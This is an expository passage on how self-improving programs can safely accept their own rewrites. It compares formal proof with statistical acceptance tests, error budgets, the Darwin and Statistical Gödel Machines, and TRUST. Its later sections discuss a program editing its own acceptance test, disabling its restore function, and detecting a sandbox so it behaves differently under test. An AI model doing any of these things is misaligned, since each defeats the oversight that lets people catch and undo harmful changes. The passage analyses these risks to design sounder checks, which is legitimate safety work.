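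Statistical acceptance can use a smaller δ at each successive rewrite. With the shrinking error budget used for repeated policy replacement, the chance of ever accepting a bad change stays below 5 percent, however many changes there are. By the billionth rewrite, Hoeffding's inequality requires only 15 times as many trials as a single test at δ = 0.05. About 1.15 million independent trials are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a failure probability of 10^−100. At that level, a fault in the random number generator is a far more likely source of error than bad luck.

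The reply is weaker when the improvements are small. If performance can only range from 0 to 1, a billion successive improvements must average less than a billionth each. Confirming a gain that small at the billionth rewrite would take roughly 2 × 10^19 trials with Hoeffding's inequality. If the user instead allows a tolerance of 0.01 at each rewrite, the permitted losses soon add up to more than the entire range. Statistical acceptance therefore suits a system that makes occasional large changes better than one that makes a billion tiny ones.

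Proof has its own sources of error. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, says that serious errors in published proofs are common. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, though, and the flawed proofs more often support true claims than false ones. Schmidhuber's machine avoids human slips by building proofs only from permitted steps. But he notes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine can at best prove statements that hold with some probability. If each rewrite is checked once, with an independent one-in-a-trillion chance that a hardware fault spoils the check, the chance of at least one bad check in a billion rewrites is about 0.1 percent.

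A correct proof can also cover too little of the system. Danielle Fong objected to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong that a provably correct subsystem can fail to improve the whole system in an unpredictable environment. For example, a faster search routine might return so many results that the next component slows down. The Gödel machine's theorem does cover the whole system, but only if its axioms describe the environment well enough.

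The accumulation argument matters more when the system can't recover from mistakes. If an edit makes a program slower and someone notices, they can restore the old version, and the error doesn't carry over into later rewrites. But an edit that changes the program's goals or disables the restore function may be impossible to reverse. Yudkowsky's objection to statistical testing was specifically about changes that could cause catastrophic failure.

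### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a new program fails independently with probability p on each run. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{n},$$

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A record of n runs without a failure therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. For a program used 1,000 times a day, that is eight years of use.

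For a failure rate of one in a million, raising the confidence to 99.9 percent increases the number of runs required from 3 million to 6.9 million. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion at the original confidence requires 3 billion. The earlier argument that a small δ takes relatively few extra runs therefore doesn't help with rare disasters, because p, the program's own failure rate, must also be small. A single failure in the record also raises the requirement for one in a million from 3 million runs to about 4.7 million.

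Proof has a clear advantage when the program has an exact specification. For example, if a routine that adds two 32-bit numbers gives a wrong answer for just one of the 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs, three million random tests would have less than one chance in a trillion of finding the mistake, while a proof of correctness covers every pair. Unlike correct addition, though, "doesn't harm users" isn't easy to define.

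### Keeping what has worked

Schmidhuber had used a rule based on results before he proposed the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, let a learner modify itself first and removed modifications later if they hadn't paid off. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v_1, …, v_k be the times of the modifications still in place. At each check, the algorithm requires

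$$\frac{R(t)}{t}<\frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1}<\dots<\frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}.$$

The average reward since each modification must be higher than the average reward since the previous modification. If it isn't, the algorithm undoes the latest modification and checks again.

Suppose the learner modified itself at step 400, when its total reward was 120, and at step 700, when it was 240. By step 1,000 the total is 340. The average reward per step is 0.340 over the whole run, 0.367 since step 400 and 0.333 since step 700. The algorithm undoes the second modification and keeps the first. With a total of 500, the averages would have been 0.500, 0.633 and 0.867, and the algorithm would have kept both modifications.

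This rule accounts for long-term effects, including how one modification helps or hinders later ones, but it doesn't specify a probability of error. In a stable environment, a single modification with no effect has about an even chance of surviving any one check. If rewards rise for some outside reason, harmful modifications can survive too. A bad modification also stays in effect until the next check. Schmidhuber raises a more basic problem with trial runs, which is that if the aim is to maximise reward over a whole lifetime, a complete test of one program uses up that lifetime.

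AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, tested each new neural network before adopting it. The new network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent of them, or at least 221. An equally strong network would pass about 2 percent of the time. The table shows how often networks of different strengths would pass, assuming independent games with no draws.

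| True chance of winning each game | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

The gate seldom let a weaker network through, but it also rejected most small improvements. It didn't limit the total chance of error across repeated tests, so among 100 challengers exactly as strong as the current network, at least one would pass with a probability of about 87 percent. Such a mistake does little harm in Go, where training can continue and the old network is still on disk. DeepMind dropped the gate in its successor program, AlphaZero, which updated a single network continually.

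*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) uses results to decide which changes to accept in coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software. The agents edit their own code, and the system, in the words of *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), "relaxes the proof requirement to empirical validation". It keeps an archive of agents and chooses parents from it for further editing, rather than replacing a single current agent, so a bad agent doesn't displace a good one.

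However, an archive makes the best score unreliable. If 80 agents each solved 40 percent of tasks in the long run, and each were tested on its own random sample of 200 tasks, the top score would average about 48 percent, even though no agent is better than the others. Anyone choosing an agent for use would need to test it again on new tasks.

A good agent may be poor at producing better ones. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, that guides its search using the results of all of an agent's descendants. This is closer to the Gödel machine's comparison, which includes the value of future rewrites.

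In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't modify the code that maintains the archive and selects parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that later systems, including one called Hyperagents, make the modification procedure itself editable. A statistical guarantee holds only if the acceptance test stays outside the editable code, because otherwise an accepted edit could lower the threshold for all later edits. The Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher, but only after the existing searcher has found a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

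### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Gödel machine's loop of proposing and accepting changes but replaces the proof with a confidence test and an error budget. Its Statistical Gödel Machine runs the current and proposed versions in pairs that share a random seed, and records the difference in performance. A screening test that takes little compute discards weak proposals. Those that pass get a longer confirmation test, and the system adopts a proposal only if a lower confidence bound on the average difference is above zero or a betting test has accumulated enough evidence.

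Only confirmation tests use up the error budget. In one version, confirmation k receives

$$\delta_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

and these shares add up to δ over an unlimited number of confirmations. At δ = 0.05, the imaginary gambler must turn 1 unit of money into 40 to pass the first confirmation, 2,200 to pass the tenth and 32,800 to pass the fortieth.

In one experiment, the program chose how finely to divide an interval when calculating integrals, and each proposal changed that setting. At one accuracy level, adopting every proposal that passed the screening test led to at least one harmful change in 76.5 percent of runs. When proposals also had to pass a confirmation test, no run had a harmful change, but this took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A fixed 5 percent test at every confirmation also produced no harmful changes, so the experiment supports retesting more than it supports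 the error budget. The problem had only 36 integrals, so the program could have calculated all of them and compared the settings exactly.

A simulation with artificial rewards shows the budget's effect more clearly. Wu and colleagues ran each setting 2,000 times for 40 rounds. When the better proposals improved performance by 0.25, the system with the budget accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 0.15 percent of runs, compared with 3.95 percent for a fixed 5 percent test. It accepted almost as many improvements, 5.0 per run instead of 5.4. When the better proposals gained only 0.10, it accepted 0.3 improvements per run instead of 1.3 and missed about 17. With the budget, no run in any of the four settings adopted a strictly harmful change, but the upper limit of the researchers' interval for the true rate is still 0.19 percent.

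Small gains were hard to confirm because each test could use at most 512 observations. A proposal with a gain of 0.10 had a 24 percent chance of passing the first confirmation and a 1 percent chance of passing the fortieth. Wu and colleagues calculate that no valid test with the same data and error allowance could raise the chance at the fortieth above 4 percent. They also prove that, in this setting, a system with a fixed limit on observations per test and a finite error budget will almost surely stop accepting changes eventually. A fixed number of yes-or-no observations can provide only a limited amount of evidence for an improvement, while the amount required keeps growing. The user can delay the stop by making later tests larger.

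The results for neural networks are less convincing. The first version of the paper reported that the system had accepted changes to a CIFAR-10 image classifier and to a program that learned to land a simulated spacecraft. A later revision no longer counts either change as certified. The classifier gained an average of 2.35 percentage points over 25 pairs of training runs, but the lower bound on the gain was −79.66 points. The gain was almost certainly real, because individual runs varied by less than a point, but confirming it with Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.1 would take about 8,300 pairs, because the inequality allows for differences of up to 100 points either way.

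### Limiting the share of bad updates

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of accepting any harmful change, because a single one can do permanent damage. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad. Their method, TRUST, is for agents that edit their prompts, memory, tools and workflow but not their underlying language model. It uses a betting test and gives later tests a larger error allowance after each accepted update.

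They tried it for 30 rounds on three sets of question-answering and programming tasks, with two language models. They compared it with a greedy rule, which accepts any update with a higher validation score; PACE, which controls errors only within each round; and two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's test. The table averages the results over the six combinations of task set and model.

| Acceptance rule | Final gain in percentage points | Accepted updates that were not improvements |
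|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein | 0 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The Bernstein version accepted nothing, and the Hoeffding version accepted three updates in all 30 runs. The strict error budget prevented mistakes mainly by blocking updates. The greedy rule did surprisingly well even though almost half its accepted updates were not improvements, probably because most of the errors were small and later updates made up for them. But it was less stable than TRUST, with its largest drop from an earlier peak averaging 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

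TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its results. Gao and colleagues set the permitted share of bad updates at 30 percent and, for the guarantee, counted an update as bad only if it lowered the score by at least 10 percentage points. The theorem also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing the same 200 validation tasks, and Gao's team doesn't know how to determine that limit from data. Limiting the share of bad updates makes sense for prompt edits, which are easy to reverse, but it offers little protection if one bad update can permanently disable the system's safeguards.

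### Testing a program in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without affecting real users. Testing the new program there removes the main reason the earlier methods need so much data, because data from the new program itself need no importance weights. In the ten-step example, six trajectories from the new policy gave as much evidence as about 60,000 from the old one. A sandbox can also run many copies of the program at once, so 3 million trials may take hours instead of years.

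Test results apply to real use only if the program behaves the same way in both. Go satisfies this condition almost perfectly, because a test game has the same rules as any other game. In most applications, tests match real use less closely. If a new version has a memory leak that causes a crash after 30 days, no number of one-day tests will reveal it. A million clean one-day runs would give an upper limit of three in a million on the rate of failure within a day, but no limit on the rate within a month.

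An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how much test conditions can matter. On ImageNet-100, a collection of labelled photographs, a change to the training method appeared to raise accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in four pairs of short training runs. In 12 pairs of runs more than twice as long, it lowered accuracy by 4 points. The gain in the short runs may have been due to chance, or the change may help early in training and do harm later. If it does harm later, more short runs would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

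A program might also detect that it is in a sandbox, perhaps from an artificial date or the absence of network traffic, and act differently there. Random sampling inside the sandbox can't reveal this. If the program is simple enough, a proof from its code might help by showing that its output depends only on the task it receives and that it has no access to the clock or the network. Test results from a random sample of real tasks would then carry over to later tasks from the same source. For a large neural network, such a proof would rule out less, because the wording of a task may show that it is a test.
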